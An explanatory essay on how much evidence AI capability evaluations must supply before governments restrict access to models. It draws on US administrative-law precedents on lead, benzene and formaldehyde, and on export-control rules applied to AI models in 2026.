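# What evidentiary standard capability evaluations should meet before governments restrict access to AI models

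## What must a government prove before it restricts a model?

A capability evaluation tests what an AI model can do. Developers, government institutes and outside research groups run these tests before and after a model's release. The tests that matter most here concern breaking into computer systems and making biological weapons. Governments have begun to treat the results as grounds for access restrictions, which are any government acts that limit who may use a model or obtain its weights (the numbers learned in training, which anyone who has them can copy and run).

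A government that restricts a model is claiming that open access would lead to harm and that restricting access would prevent some of it. That is a much larger claim than a test result, which is a score under set conditions. How much evidence the government needs depends partly on which body of law it uses. The legal terms for these standards of evidence predate AI, and even lawyers confuse them.

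### How testers measure a dangerous capability

Developers of general-purpose models can show that they comply with the European Union's AI Act by following its Code of Practice. The code calls for model evaluations aimed at each serious risk a developer identifies. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, gives benchmarks, red teaming and human uplift studies as examples. Benchmarks come in two different forms, so we can count four kinds of evaluation.

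The cheapest kind of capability evaluation is a question set. Testers ask the model a few hundred questions with known answers and count the correct ones, which shows what the model knows but not much about what it can do. For automated tasks, testers give the model tools and a goal, such as breaking into a deliberately weak server and retrieving a hidden file, and a program checks whether it succeeded. In expert red-teaming, specialists spend hours or days trying to get dangerous help from the model and then judge how good the help was, so the result depends heavily on who the specialists were. The slowest and most expensive kind is a controlled trial with people. Researchers randomly assign volunteers to use either the model or an alternative, such as internet search alone, and compare how well the two groups do. The difference is the model's uplift, which is how much the model improves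 a person's performance on a task compared with a stated alternative.

All four depend on elicitation, which is the testers' effort to bring out a model's full ability through prompts, tools and repeated attempts. Outside testers often have too little access or time to do this well. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that they can often only send prompts and read answers, with no view of the model's internal workings, and that they get days rather than weeks. The research group Apollo and Britain's AI security institute had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Limited access leads to false negatives, where testers miss a dangerous capability. It can also lead to false positives, where testers overstate a capability because they lack the time to rerun a surprising result or the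 context to interpret it. A government that relies on a hurried test can therefore fail to restrict a dangerous model or restrict one needlessly.

### What a government can do to a model

The mildest restriction is a request that a developer delay a model's release, perhaps so that officials can test it themselves. The request has no legal force, although a company that sells to the government may not feel free to refuse. A stricter option is to release the model only to customers whom the developer or the government has approved. In mid-2026 the US government asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 in this way, according to the German broadcaster DW.

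A licence requirement means that a company must by law obtain permission before it supplies the model to some class of people. Under American export controls, the Commerce Department can impose one quickly by sending a company an is-informed letter, a notice that it now needs a licence for specified exports. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Mayer Brown, calls the extension of these controls to AI models unprecedented.

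A recall is one of the more severe restrictions, since it takes a model away from people who already use it. The *Overview of the Code of Practice* (artificialintelligenceact.eu, 2025) lists recalls among the enforcement actions the European Commission can take from 2 August 2026.

The order of severity is only rough. A two-week recall may be less severe for a developer than a licence requirement that lasts for years, and a licence requirement can have the same effect as a recall. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) recounts that Anthropic disabled two models after the US government ordered it in June 2026 to suspend foreign nationals' access to them.

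### Burden, standard and review

Lawyers distinguish between the burden of proof, the standard of proof and the standard of review. The party with the burden of proof must supply the evidence, and loses if it falls short. The standard of proof is how convinced the first decision-maker must be that a fact is true. The standard of review is how closely a court checks a decision that an agency has already made. The National Law Review (2014) draws much the same distinctions from a Nevada Supreme Court ruling.

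The Supreme Court's decision in *E.M.D. Sales, Inc. v. Carrera* (2025) illustrates both the burden and the standard of proof. Sales representatives sued a food distributor for unpaid overtime, and the company replied that they were "outside salesmen", whom the law exempts. Federal law places the burden on the employer, so the representatives did not have to disprove the exemption. The trial court ruled against the company because it had not proved the exemption by "clear and convincing evidence". The Supreme Court held that the company needed only a preponderance, meaning that the fact is more likely true than not, and sent the case back, so the company might now win on the same evidence.

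The Supreme Court's *Biestek v. Berryhill* (2019) illustrates the standard of review. The Social Security Administration denied Michael Biestek, a former construction worker, disability benefits for part of the period he claimed. It relied on an expert who testified that the economy had 240,000 jobs for bench assemblers and 120,000 for sorters, work that Biestek could supposedly do. The expert refused to hand over the private surveys behind these figures. The reviewing courts considered whether the agency's record held enough evidence to support its finding, rather than counting the jobs themselves, and the Supreme Court held that the expert's refusal did not automatically disqualify the testimony.

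A court that upholds a restriction on an AI model under a lenient standard of review has found only that the agency could reasonably think the model is dangerous, not that it is dangerous.

### The ladder of standards

American law has a rough scale of standards of proof, from weak grounds to near certainty. The Congressional Research Service's *Standards of Proof in Federal Criminal Law* (2026) sets out most of them and gives the general principle that the less severe the government's intrusion, the less proof it needs. For example, a police officer needs reasonable suspicion, which is more than a hunch, to pat down someone's outer clothing, and probable cause to make an arrest.

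These legal standards have no official percentages. Preponderance comes closest, since courts describe it as anything above fifty per cent, but the Supreme Court has said that probable cause cannot be expressed as a number. For Judicature's *Legal Standards By The Numbers* (2016), 124 judges, nearly all from state trial courts, assigned percentages to six standards. The table gives their averages for five of them. The survey did not include substantial evidence.

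| Standard | What the decision-maker needs | Judges' average |
|---|---|---|
| Reasonable suspicion | Specific facts that reasonably point to wrongdoing | 42% |
| Probable cause | A "fair probability" | 50% |
| Substantial evidence | Evidence that a reasonable mind might accept as adequate | no figure |
| Preponderance of the evidence | More likely true than not | 54% |
| Clear and convincing evidence | Highly probable | 73% |
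| Beyond a reasonable doubt | Firmly convinced | 90% |

The judges disagreed much more about reasonable suspicion than about preponderance. The standard deviations were 22.5 and 5.4 percentage points, so two judges could easily have had quite different thresholds in mind for reasonable suspicion. The judges also put probable cause almost level with preponderance, although the law sets it lower. They were a convenience sample drawn from training conferences, and their answers don't establish what the law requires. But the results suggest that the wording of the lowest standards constrains a decision-maker less than the wording of those in the middle.

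Substantial evidence is hard to rank among standards of proof because it is mainly a test that courts apply on review. It is usually placed between probable cause and preponderance of the evidence, as the legal publisher Nolo does. In *Biestek*, the Supreme Court called the phrase a "term of art" for how courts review an agency's factfinding and said that the threshold "is not high".

Agencies have confused the two uses. The D.C. Circuit's *Francis J. Charlton, Appellant, v. Federal Trade Commission* (1976) concerned a lawyer whom the Commission had disciplined for passing on a confidential document. The Commission had concluded that it needed only substantial evidence, which it described as "something less than the weight of the evidence". The appeals court said that preponderance of the evidence is "rock bottom" for whoever first finds the facts in a civil case. It vacated the order and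 told the Commission to weigh the evidence again.

The confusion is understandable, because the Administrative Procedure Act, which governs how federal agencies act, uses "substantial evidence" in its provisions on both court review and agency hearings. The Supreme Court held in *Steadman v. SEC* (1981) that the phrase has a different meaning in each. When a court reviews an agency's decision, it means evidence that a reasonable mind might accept. In an agency's own formal hearings, it means a preponderance of the evidence, and whoever proposes the order bears the burden of proof. The hearing rule applies only when a statute requires the agency to decide on a formal record, so it doesn't cover an agency that restricts a model by letter without such a hearing.

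A developer might argue that an order could cost it so much that the government should have to meet a higher standard than preponderance. *E.M.D. Sales* offers some support, since the Supreme Court noted there that a higher standard may apply when the government takes "unusual coercive action" against an individual. But the Court's examples concern people losing their citizenship, which is very different from a company losing customers. *Steadman* also weighs against the argument. The Securities and Exchange Commission had permanently barred a fund manager from associating with any investment adviser, and the manager argued that so heavy a sanction required clear and convincing evidence. The Supreme Court replied that Congress had chosen preponderance and that it was not for judges to decide whether the choice was wise. The lower court did consider severity, however, when it told the Commission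 to explain why a lighter sanction would not be enough.

### Four factual links

All of these standards apply to facts, so it matters which facts the government has to show. Its case for restricting a model breaks into four:

1. The model has the dangerous capability.
2. The people of concern can reach that capability despite the developer's safeguards.
3. The model adds risk beyond what other available models and tools already allow.
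4. The restriction would reduce that added risk.

No statute sets out this list, and some laws let a government act after proving less. But someone who accepts that the model has the capability and doubts any of the other three points has no obvious reason to support the restriction.

A model may have a dangerous capability that outsiders cannot reach, because safeguards can block it. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) assesses companies' published safety policies against a scheme with two paired thresholds. If a measure of danger crosses the first, a measure of how well the safeguards work must cross the second. A developer can therefore argue either that its model lacks the capability or that the model has it and the safeguards work. A government has to rebut both arguments, and a single test will rarely be enough. Charnock and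 colleagues point out that the protections on a public model can hide the full extent of its capabilities, so testers who want to measure them need a version with the protections off. A result from that version does not show whether an outsider could jailbreak the released model, that is, get it to give help that its protections are meant to block.

A model's score shows its added risk, or marginal risk, only if testers run the same tasks on the rival models, search engines and specialist software that an attacker could use instead. Without that baseline, a government could restrict a model for providing information already available in a library. Stelling and colleagues observe that several companies measure risk relative to their competitors, and warn that this could weaken standards across the industry. If each release only has to be little worse than the last, risk can grow through a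 series of releases that each seem acceptable. This concern seems right, but it is a reason to choose the baseline carefully.

Capability tests provide less evidence about whether a restriction would work than about anything else the government must prove. Its success depends on whom the order covers, whether those people have substitutes, whether copies of the weights are already circulating, and what defenders lose when they lose access too.

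Uncertainty also compounds across the links. Suppose an official is 80% sure of the capability, and 80% sure of each of the three further links given the ones before it. The probability that the whole case holds is then 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 41%, so the case fails the preponderance test even though each link passes it. The official should know these odds but may still have reason to act, since a two-in-five chance of preventing a catastrophe may be worth a great deal.

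An invented example shows how much one good evaluation can establish. A government institute tests a new model, Heron, with its safeguards switched off. It gives Heron 100 tasks, each to write a working attack on a software flaw. Heron completes 70, compared with 15 for the developer's previous model, and a second run gives nearly the same result. This is strong evidence that Heron can write such attacks. The government then orders the developer to cut off all foreign users.

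The institute never tested the public version of Heron. Its filters might block almost every such request, or an attacker might get past them in an afternoon. The institute also didn't run the 100 tasks on a rival model that anyone can download, which might complete 68 of them, or 10. And if the attackers the government has in mind already hold accounts in the names of domestic companies, the order won't stop them, but it will cut off foreign hospitals that were using Heron to find the same flaws before the attackers do.

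## How much proof do American courts ask of an agency acting on uncertain science?

If the developer in the invented example sued over the order against Heron, an American court would normally apply the Administrative Procedure Act. It would check whether the agency had legal authority to act and whether the evidence before the agency gave it reasonable grounds. Congress has exempted export controls from most of this review, and judges tend to defer more when the government cites national security. For ordinary agency action, courts have developed the rules over fifty years of disputes about lead, benzene, formaldehyde and nuclear waste, in which officials also had to act before scientists agreed.

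### Reasons and records

The default test is arbitrary-and-capricious review, and the leading case is *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983). In 1981 the federal car safety agency dropped a rule that would have required airbags or automatic seatbelts in new cars. Carmakers planned to comply almost entirely by installing automatic belts that people could detach, and the agency doubted that enough people would leave them attached. The Supreme Court ruled against the agency, mainly because it hadn't explained why it didn't require airbags instead.

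*Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025), a legal analysis of how the government could restrict dangerous models, quotes the Supreme Court's list of faults in agency decisions. An agency loses if it relied on factors that Congress did not intend it to consider, ignored an important aspect of the problem, gave an explanation that contradicts its evidence, or reached a conclusion too implausible to be explained by expertise or a difference of view.

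The car safety agency had argued that the evidence was uncertain because nobody knew how many people would use the belts. The Court accepted that regulators often have to decide before the data are conclusive. But an agency can't justify a decision just by citing "substantial uncertainty". It has to explain what evidence it has and how that evidence led to its decision.

Some statutes require courts to look for substantial evidence instead, as they also do when an agency decides after a formal hearing. In *Biestek*, the disability benefits case, the Supreme Court said this means more than a "mere scintilla". The evidence only has to be enough for a reasonable mind to accept the agency's conclusion, so an agency can pass the test even if a judge finds the other side's evidence more persuasive. Courts disagree about whether the test is stricter than arbitrary-and-capricious review. The Fifth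 Circuit, a federal appeals court, has held that Congress put the substantial-evidence test into consumer safety law to get closer scrutiny. The D.C. Circuit held in 1984, in an opinion by Antonin Scalia, that both tests require the same amount of factual support.

Under either test, the court normally looks only at the administrative record, which is the material the agency had before it when it decided. Suppose the government institute tests Heron's public version a week after the order and gets past its filters in an afternoon. The government can't use that result to defend the original order, although it can issue a new one.

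The agency must also defend its decision on the reasons it gave at the time. In February 2025 the US transportation secretary sent a letter ending a federal agreement on New York's congestion charge. The Regulatory Review's *Week in Review* (2026) reports that a federal judge found the termination arbitrary and capricious, because the secretary had not engaged with the administrative record and had offered only "conclusory statements". A short letter stating that tests show a model is dangerous would be open to the same objection.

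### Lead: acting on suggestive evidence

The D.C. Circuit's *Ethyl Corporation v. Environmental Protection Agency* (1976) is probably the most useful precedent for a government that wants to act early. The Clean Air Act let the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) regulate fuel additives whose emissions "will endanger the public health or welfare". In 1973 the EPA ordered refiners to cut the lead in gasoline in steps over five years. Nobody disputed that lead is poisonous in large amounts, or that gasoline engines put about 90% of the lead into the air. The parties disagreed about how much of that lead reached people's blood and whether it harmed them at those levels. People also take in lead from food, paint and dust, so researchers could not easily isolate the effect of gasoline.

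The EPA had three kinds of evidence:

- Calculations suggested that the air in parts of large cities could bring an average adult's blood to 40 micrograms of lead per 100 grams. The EPA treated this level as a warning sign, and the Public Health Service treated 80 as unequivocal poisoning.
- Population studies found that blood lead rose with air lead within cities, but not consistently between them. None of these studies could measure what people ate.
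- Two small clinical studies did account for diet, and found that airborne lead supplied a significant share of the lead in people's blood, close to what the calculations had predicted.

The companies relied on a study of seven cities that found elevated blood lead in very few adults. The EPA discounted the study because of flaws in its methods.

A panel of three judges first struck down the EPA's rules on lead in gasoline. According to Environmental Law Reporter's *D.C. Circuit Voids EPA Plan to Lower Lead Content of Gasoline* (1975), the panel demanded "a high quantum of proof". The full court reheard the case and upheld the rules by five votes to four. Judge Skelly Wright reasoned that a hurricane can endanger a town it never hits, so a law about danger lets an agency act before anyone is hurt. The EPA could rely on "the inconclusive but suggestive results of numerous studies", though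 not on "hunches or wild guesses". Wright added that the court might well have upheld a decision not to regulate lead.

The companies argued that the harm must at least be probable. The court rejected this too, because danger depends on both probability and severity, and a smaller chance of a greater harm may be enough. A 5% chance of 10,000 deaths has the same expected number of deaths as a 50% chance of 1,000, although the court did not reduce its reasoning to a formula. It drew on *Reserve Mining* (1975), in which another appeals court relied on an "acceptable but unproved medical theory" to find that asbestos-like waste in Lake Superior endangered health. That court gave the mining company a reasonable time to stop dumping, and the EPA gave refiners five years. By the same logic, weak evidence about an AI model would support a staged restriction better than an immediate recall.

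*Ethyl* also bears on marginal risk. The court let the EPA count gasoline's lead on top of the lead people got elsewhere, although the companies wanted it judged in isolation. If the air adds 30 micrograms and food adds another 30, the total of 60 may be dangerous even though neither source is dangerous alone. A government might make the same argument about a dozen AI models that each help attackers a little. I think the analogy is weak, because lead from different sources accumulates in the body, whereas an attacker can often replace one model with another. The Clean Air Act addressed substitution by requiring the EPA, before banning an additive outright, to find that the likely replacement would not be just as dangerous.

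### Benzene: finding a significant risk first

In 1978 the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) cut the permitted level of benzene in workplace air from 10 parts per million to 1. It had ample evidence that benzene causes leukaemia at high exposures, but very little that it does so at 10 parts per million or below. A study by Dow Chemical had found three leukaemia deaths among 594 workers with low exposures, when 0.2 were expected. The researchers did not consider this proof, because all three had probably worked with other suspect chemicals, and because none of the more heavily exposed workers had died of leukaemia.

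OSHA based its limit on a standing policy rather than on that study. The policy was to assume that no level of a carcinogen is safe unless industry proved otherwise, and then to set the lowest feasible limit. The new limit would cost industry about $266 million in equipment and around $200 million more in the first year, and would lower exposure for about 35,000 workers. An industry witness calculated that it would prevent at most two cancer deaths every six years. OSHA rejected the calculation but offered no estimate of its own.

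In *Industrial Union Department, AFL-CIO v. American Petroleum Institute* (1980), the U.S. Supreme Court struck down OSHA's stricter limit on workplace exposure to benzene. The statute defined a safety standard as one "reasonably necessary or appropriate to provide safe or healthful employment". Justice Stevens reasoned in the lead opinion that "safe" does not mean free of risk, since few people would call driving a car or breathing city air unsafe. OSHA therefore first had to find that workers faced a significant risk at the existing limit. Its explanation filled 184 printed pages but did not include that finding, and the Court would not supply it.

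Stevens also wrote that OSHA had to show it was "at least more likely than not" that a significant risk existed. The harm itself did not have to be probable. Stevens gave one in a thousand as an example of odds of death that a reasonable person might well find significant, and one in a billion as odds that clearly are not significant. So an agency might only have to show that there is probably a one-in-a-thousand chance of death. Applied to AI, this standard would require a government to show that a model probably creates a significant chance of an attack, even if an attack is unlikely.

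Stevens also wrote that OSHA did not need scientific certainty, and that it could use cautious assumptions supported by reputable scientists, even at the risk of protecting workers too much. Only three of the nine justices joined this part of the opinion, which includes the passage on the burden of proof, so it carries less authority than the requirement to find a significant risk. OSHA adopted the same limit of 1 part per million in 1987, this time with numerical estimates of the risk. An agency that applied a no-safe-level policy to AI, by restricting every model that knows anything useful about pathogens, would run into the same problem as OSHA's first attempt under a similarly worded statute.

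### Formaldehyde: precise estimates from poor data

An agency that quantifies a risk faces a different problem. The Fifth Circuit's *Gulf South Insulation v. United States Consumer Product Safety Commission* (1983) concerned a foam that builders pumped into walls, where it gave off formaldehyde. The Commission banned the foam in homes and schools, partly because an industry institute had found that high doses of formaldehyde gave rats nasal cancer. The Commission fed the rat results and measurements from 1,164 insulated homes into a computer model, which estimated that living in such a home for nine years added a cancer risk of between 0 and 51 in a million.

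The court accepted that the foam appreciably raised formaldehyde levels in homes, but it vacated the ban. The Commission wanted to know the risk in an average home, yet a large percentage of the measurements came from homes whose occupants had complained. The Commission had not explained this choice or why it had not tested homes at random. The court also objected to drawing a precise estimate from one experiment with 240 rats, since 20 more or 20 fewer tumours would have changed the result drastically. The industry had eleven studies covering some 10,000 workers, none of which found a statistically significant increase in cancer. The Commission replied that these studies were small and did not account for how much formaldehyde the workers had breathed, or for how long.

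AI testers could make the same mistake the Commission made with the complaint homes. Jailbreaks reported by users prove that people can get past a model's safeguards, but they are a poor basis for estimating how often a typical attacker would succeed.

The Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) asked the court to rehear the case. It argued that a New York University animal study had closely corroborated the first one, and that the court was wrong to require precise cancer estimates. The second argument has some force, since a range that starts at zero does not claim much precision. The ruling stood, but other judges have been more lenient. Environmental Law Reporter's *Public Citizen Health Research Group v. Tyson* summarises a decision on ethylene oxide, a gas that hospitals use to sterilise equipment. The court held that studies with individual flaws could together show a significant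 risk, and it accepted a risk model based on data from an animal study. *Gulf South* therefore does not rule out basing an estimate on a single study. Whether a court accepts the estimate depends partly on what the other evidence shows and how much precision the agency claims.

### Predictions and missing data

The Supreme Court took a more lenient approach to predictions in *Baltimore Gas & Electric Co. v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (1983). The Nuclear Regulatory Commission had told its licensing boards to assume that permanently buried nuclear waste would release no radiation. No one could test this assumption because no permanent repository had been built. The D.C. Circuit held that the Commission had disregarded the uncertainty, but the Supreme Court unanimously reversed. It said that courts must generally be at their most deferential when an agency makes predictions within its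 expertise "at the frontiers of science".

The Commission had given the Court good reasons to trust it. It had openly discussed what could go wrong, and it had offset an optimistic assumption about burial with pessimistic ones elsewhere, such as that all the radioactive gases in the fuel would escape before burial. An agency that predicts how attackers will use next year's models could ask for similar deference, but its claim would be weaker on a question it could answer by running a test today.

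In *FCC v. Prometheus Radio Project* (2021), the Supreme Court unanimously upheld a decision that an agency had made with little data. The Federal Communications Commission had relaxed its limits on how many broadcasters and newspapers one company could own in the same area. An appeals court objected that the Commission had too little evidence about the effect on women and minority owners. The Supreme Court ruled that the Commission had repeatedly asked the public for data and reasonably weighed the little it received, and that the Administrative Procedure Act doesn't generally require agencies to run their own studies. On that reasoning, a government could restrict an AI model without first paying for a controlled trial with volunteers.

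Courts may make an exception for tests that are simple and decisive. OSHA's benzene rule also banned skin contact with the liquid, although studies disagreed about whether skin absorbs it. An expert testified that a simple test would settle the matter, and the appeals court held that OSHA had to run it before making an industry change long-established practices. The Supreme Court said that the appeals court may have been right, but decided the point on other grounds. The institute that tested Heron did not run its 100 tasks on a downloadable rival, though it could presumably have done so within days, and a judge who followed the appeals court would want to know why.

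### How much depends on the statute's wording

Judges seem to have trusted regulators somewhat less in the 1980s than in the 1970s, but the statutes they applied also differed. In *Ethyl*, the D.C. Circuit compared two sections of the Clean Air Act. One covered fuel additives that "will endanger" health. The other covered pollutants that have "an adverse effect" on health, and the court read it as requiring proof of actual harm. The court thought the stricter wording made sense because listing a pollutant under that section forced every state to control it on a fixed timetable, with little regard to cost.

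OSHA's statute required standards to be "reasonably necessary", and the Consumer Product Safety Commission had to find an "unreasonable risk of injury". Under both statutes, courts also had to look for substantial evidence, whereas the EPA in *Ethyl* only had to show a rational basis for its decision. The year after the benzene case, the Supreme Court upheld OSHA's limits on cotton dust in *American Textile Manufacturers Institute v. Donovan* (1981) and held that once OSHA has found a significant risk, it does not have to weigh a standard's benefits against its costs. Congress can also put the burden of proof on the company. Stevens noted in the benzene case that some laws on toxic substances require whoever opposes a rule to prove that the substance is safe.

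Congress can require less proof for milder measures. In *Chemical Manufacturers Association v. US Environmental Protection Agency* (1988), the D.C. Circuit held that the EPA could make companies test their chemicals if it had a "more-than-theoretical basis" for thinking that people were exposed at levels that posed an unreasonable risk. The agency did not have to prove the risk first, since the purpose of testing was to find out whether it existed. An AI statute could similarly let an agency rely on weak evidence to order further tests or to have testers given a version of the model with its safeguards off, but require stronger evidence to restrict the model.

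### What Loper Bright changed

In *Ethyl*, the court gave "great deference" to the EPA's reading of "will endanger". A court could not do that today, because the Supreme Court overruled *Chevron* in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024). Under *Chevron*, a forty-year-old precedent, judges accepted an agency's reasonable interpretation of an ambiguous statute. Judges now have to decide for themselves what a statute means, although they may still find an agency's view persuasive. At the hearing of a companion case, Justice Kagan asked what should happen if Congress passed a sweeping AI bill with "all kinds of delegations" to agencies, according to WatersTechnology's *Chevron's absence leaves questions for elusive AI regulation in US*.

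In *Loper Bright*, the Court said that the Administrative Procedure Act still requires deferential review of agencies' factfinding and policymaking. If a future statute let an agency restrict models that pose a "serious risk", a judge would decide what "serious risk" means but would defer to any reasonable agency finding about how many working attacks a model can write. Congress can also expressly leave a judgement to the agency, in which case the court checks that the agency stayed within the limits Congress set.

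In *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025), the Supreme Court reaffirmed that judges should be at their most deferential when an agency makes speculative or scientific assessments. The D.C. Circuit had thrown out the federal approval of an 88-mile railway in Utah because it found that the environmental study didn't adequately cover the oil drilling and refining the line would encourage. The Supreme Court reversed that decision. The ruling helps regulators, but perhaps less than it seems, because it concerned an agency that was allowing a project, under a law that requires agencies to study environmental effects but doesn't prohibit anything. Judges may look harder at an agency that is stopping a company from selling its product.

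Courts may also still defer to agencies, to some extent, on questions of law. In *Bondi v. VanDerStok* (2025), the Supreme Court upheld a federal rule on gun kits against a claim that it went beyond the statute. The Yale Journal on Regulation's *Update on VanDerStok "Deference"* (2025) argues that the Court's test was too lenient to be consistent with *Loper Bright*, and that the government has since sought the same leniency in other cases.

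For AI, lack of authority may be a bigger obstacle than lack of evidence. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court required clear permission from Congress before an agency decides a question of major economic or political significance. Brookings' *As technology races forward* argues that this ruling and *Loper Bright* have severely weakened agencies' ability to respond to AI. Thorlin's *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet* (2026) likewise finds only a narrow path to federal regulation of open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Mark and Scher have "no doubt" that a scheme for approving models would need clear permission, and they find no existing agency that has it. If they're right, a court could strike down a general licensing rule without considering any test results.

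### Is the procedure too slow for AI?

Mark and Scher also argue that ordinary rulemaking could not keep up with AI even if Congress granted the authority. An agency that wants to make a significant rule must first send a draft to the White House budget office, which can take up to 90 days to review it. The public then usually has 30 to 60 days to comment, or as many as 180 for a complex rule. The agency must respond to the comments, and the budget office can take another 90 days to review the final version. With a 60-day comment period, these steps can take 240 days, not counting the agency's research and drafting.

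If the agency also wants to send the same questions to ten or more companies, it needs separate approval under the Paperwork Reduction Act. Mark and Scher estimate that this takes up to 208 days, but the steps they list add up to 268, including the budget office's final review. In that time, a developer could release several models, and testers would find better ways to measure them. Mark and Scher conclude that Congress should exempt AI regulators from parts of this process.

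The objection is sound for general rules, such as a threshold that every developer must meet. It is much weaker for an order about one model, because agencies must invite public comment on rules but usually not on orders against a single company. An agency can also skip the comment period for a rule that involves a military or foreign affairs function, or if it has "good cause", such as an emergency. Mark and Scher cite a survey by Congress's audit office which found that agencies issued about a third of their rules without advance notice. They also describe a D.C. Circuit decision that let aviation agencies skip public comment on a 2003 rule barring people who posed a security risk from holding pilots' licences, even though the agencies issued it more than a year after the attacks of September 11. But courts read the good-cause exception narrowly, and a district judge blocked the federal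 mask mandate on public transport partly because the government had not justified using the exception.

Some statutes also let an agency act while it is still gathering evidence. In December 1975 the EPA suspended most production of the pesticides heptachlor and chlordane. Environmental Law Reporter (1977) recounts that the order exempted some minor uses, delayed the ban for corn pests until the following August and let sellers use up older stock. The agriculture secretary and the sole manufacturer argued that the EPA lacked substantial evidence, but the D.C. Circuit largely upheld the order. A similar interim order could suit an AI model, particularly if the order expired unless further tests confirmed the danger.

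These shortcuts save time on procedure, but the agency still needs evidence. OSHA first tried to impose its benzene limit as an emergency standard, due to take effect on 21 May 1977. OSHA relied on an interim study of two factories, which found at least five times the expected rate of leukaemia. The study wrongly suggested that the workers had generally breathed no more than 15 parts per million of benzene. An appeals court blocked the standard two days before it took effect, and OSHA later admitted that the study did not show that benzene causes leukaemia at such low levels.

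## What proof does export control law require?

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department skip nearly all the steps that slowed or defeated the regulators of lead, benzene and formaldehyde. The Department doesn't have to invite public comment before it acts, and a company that objects is unlikely to get a judge to weigh the evidence. The Act covers "dual-use" goods, software and technology, which have both civilian and military uses. The Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) applies it through the Export Administration Regulations, which cover much more than shipments abroad. For example, an engineer in California who shows controlled technology to a foreign colleague on a work visa has made a "deemed export" to that colleague's home country.

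Until June 2026, the government had used these powers in AI mainly to limit sales of advanced chips. That month it used them for the first time to limit who could use a model. It ordered Anthropic to deny foreign nationals access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, and lifted the order 18 days later without having published its evidence.

### How the standards are worded

Section 744.22 of BIS's export regulations requires a company to get a licence if it knows that its product is intended for military-intelligence use in China, Russia or one of several other countries. If the company doesn't know of any such intended use, BIS can still send it an is-informed letter requiring a licence for "specific exports" when there is an "unacceptable risk" that the product will end up in such use or with a military-intelligence body such as Russia's GRU.

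The regulation doesn't define "unacceptable". An official has to judge how likely the diversion is and then how much of that risk the country should tolerate, and no test result can settle the second question. The regulation also doesn't specify how sure the official must be that the risk exists. As in *Ethyl*, the leaded gasoline case, a small chance of serious harm may be enough. But the EPA had to explain its evidence in that case, and section 744.22 doesn't require officials to do so.

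The regulations are more demanding when BIS wants to put a foreign organisation on the Entity List, its blacklist of parties that Americans may not supply without a licence. BIS's *License requirements that apply to entities* calls for "reasonable cause to believe, based on specific and articulable facts", that the organisation has acted against American security or foreign policy interests or poses a significant risk of doing so. This is still a low standard, and its wording resembles the reasonable suspicion that a police officer needs for a pat-down. But officials must at least point to facts about the specific organisation.

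BIS may not put an American company on the Entity List, so the regulations demand more specific evidence against a foreign firm that BIS suspects of arming Russia than they do for a letter that stops an American developer's exports. Listing the foreign firm requires "specific and articulable facts", while the letter requires only an "unacceptable risk". The difference looks deliberate, since the Entity List section uses both phrases. Under that section, BIS needs specific and articulable facts to send a letter about a party it considers a threat in its own right, but only an unacceptable risk if it thinks the party is a front for one already on the list.

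Congress set out a third and much slower route in section 4817 of the Act, which covers "emerging and foundational technologies". According to the text on FindLaw, the President must run an interagency process to identify technologies that are essential to national security. The agencies have to invite public comment and take three factors into account:

- how far foreign countries have developed the technology;
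- how controls might affect its development in the United States;
- how well controls would limit its spread to foreign countries.

| Legal basis | Target | What officials need | Procedure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Section 744.22(b) | One company's specific exports | An "unacceptable risk" of military-intelligence use | A letter to the company |
| Section 744.11(b) | A foreign organisation | "Reasonable cause to believe, based on specific and articulable facts" | A decision by the End-User Review Committee |
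| Section 4817 | A type of technology | A finding that it is essential to national security | An interagency process with public comment |

The factors in section 4817 nearly cover two of the four facts a government needs for a sound case. An agency will learn something about marginal risk by looking at foreign development, and it has to consider whether a restriction would work when it asks whether controls would limit the technology's spread.

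Section 4817 also mentions "interim controls", such as informing a person that an export needs a licence. On a plain reading, these are controls on technology that the interagency process has already identified. The Department could reply that an interim control would be little use if it had to wait for months of public comment. That makes practical sense, but accepting it would let the Department use the power without considering any of the factors Congress attached to it.

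An is-informed letter also shifts the burden of proof. In an ordinary agency hearing, whoever proposes an order has to justify it. But a company that receives a letter under section 744.22 has to apply for a licence, and BIS reviews the application with a "presumption of denial".

### What a court can still review

Section 4821 of Title 50 of the U.S. Code exempts functions exercised under the Act from the parts of the Administrative Procedure Act on rulemaking, formal hearings and judicial review. A developer therefore can't argue that BIS was arbitrary and capricious, lacked substantial evidence or contradicted its own record.

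A company can still bring two kinds of claim. The first is constitutional, for instance that the government punished it for its speech or shut down its business without due process. The Supreme Court does not read a statute as barring such claims unless Congress has been very clear. The second is that the Department exceeded the powers Congress gave it, which is hard to prove. In *Changji Esquel Textile v. Raimondo* (2022), a Chinese textile company challenged its place on the Entity List. The D.C. Circuit required it to show that the Department had plainly overstepped its powers and violated a clear and mandatory prohibition, and refused to suspend the listing.

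Neither claim directly tests the quality of the government's evidence. A judge could agree that the Department may restrict AI models and never consider whether this model was dangerous.

The exemption also does not cover civil penalties, which the Department can impose only after a hearing on the record. A company would therefore get a formal hearing only by defying a letter. But that hearing would mainly address whether the company disobeyed, and few companies would risk heavy penalties for a chance to question the evidence behind the letter.

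### From the executive order to the letter

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026). It gave agencies 60 days to develop a classified process for measuring models' cyber capabilities. The director of the National Security Agency would then decide which models were capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Agencies also had to design a voluntary framework under which developers could give the government up to 30 days' access to such a model before releasing it to other trusted partners. The order states that it does not authorise mandatory licensing.

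The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that the order doesn't define a covered frontier model, and that a voluntary scheme could leave gaps if major developers don't join. When the Commerce Department acted against Anthropic ten days later, the agencies still had seven weeks to set the threshold.

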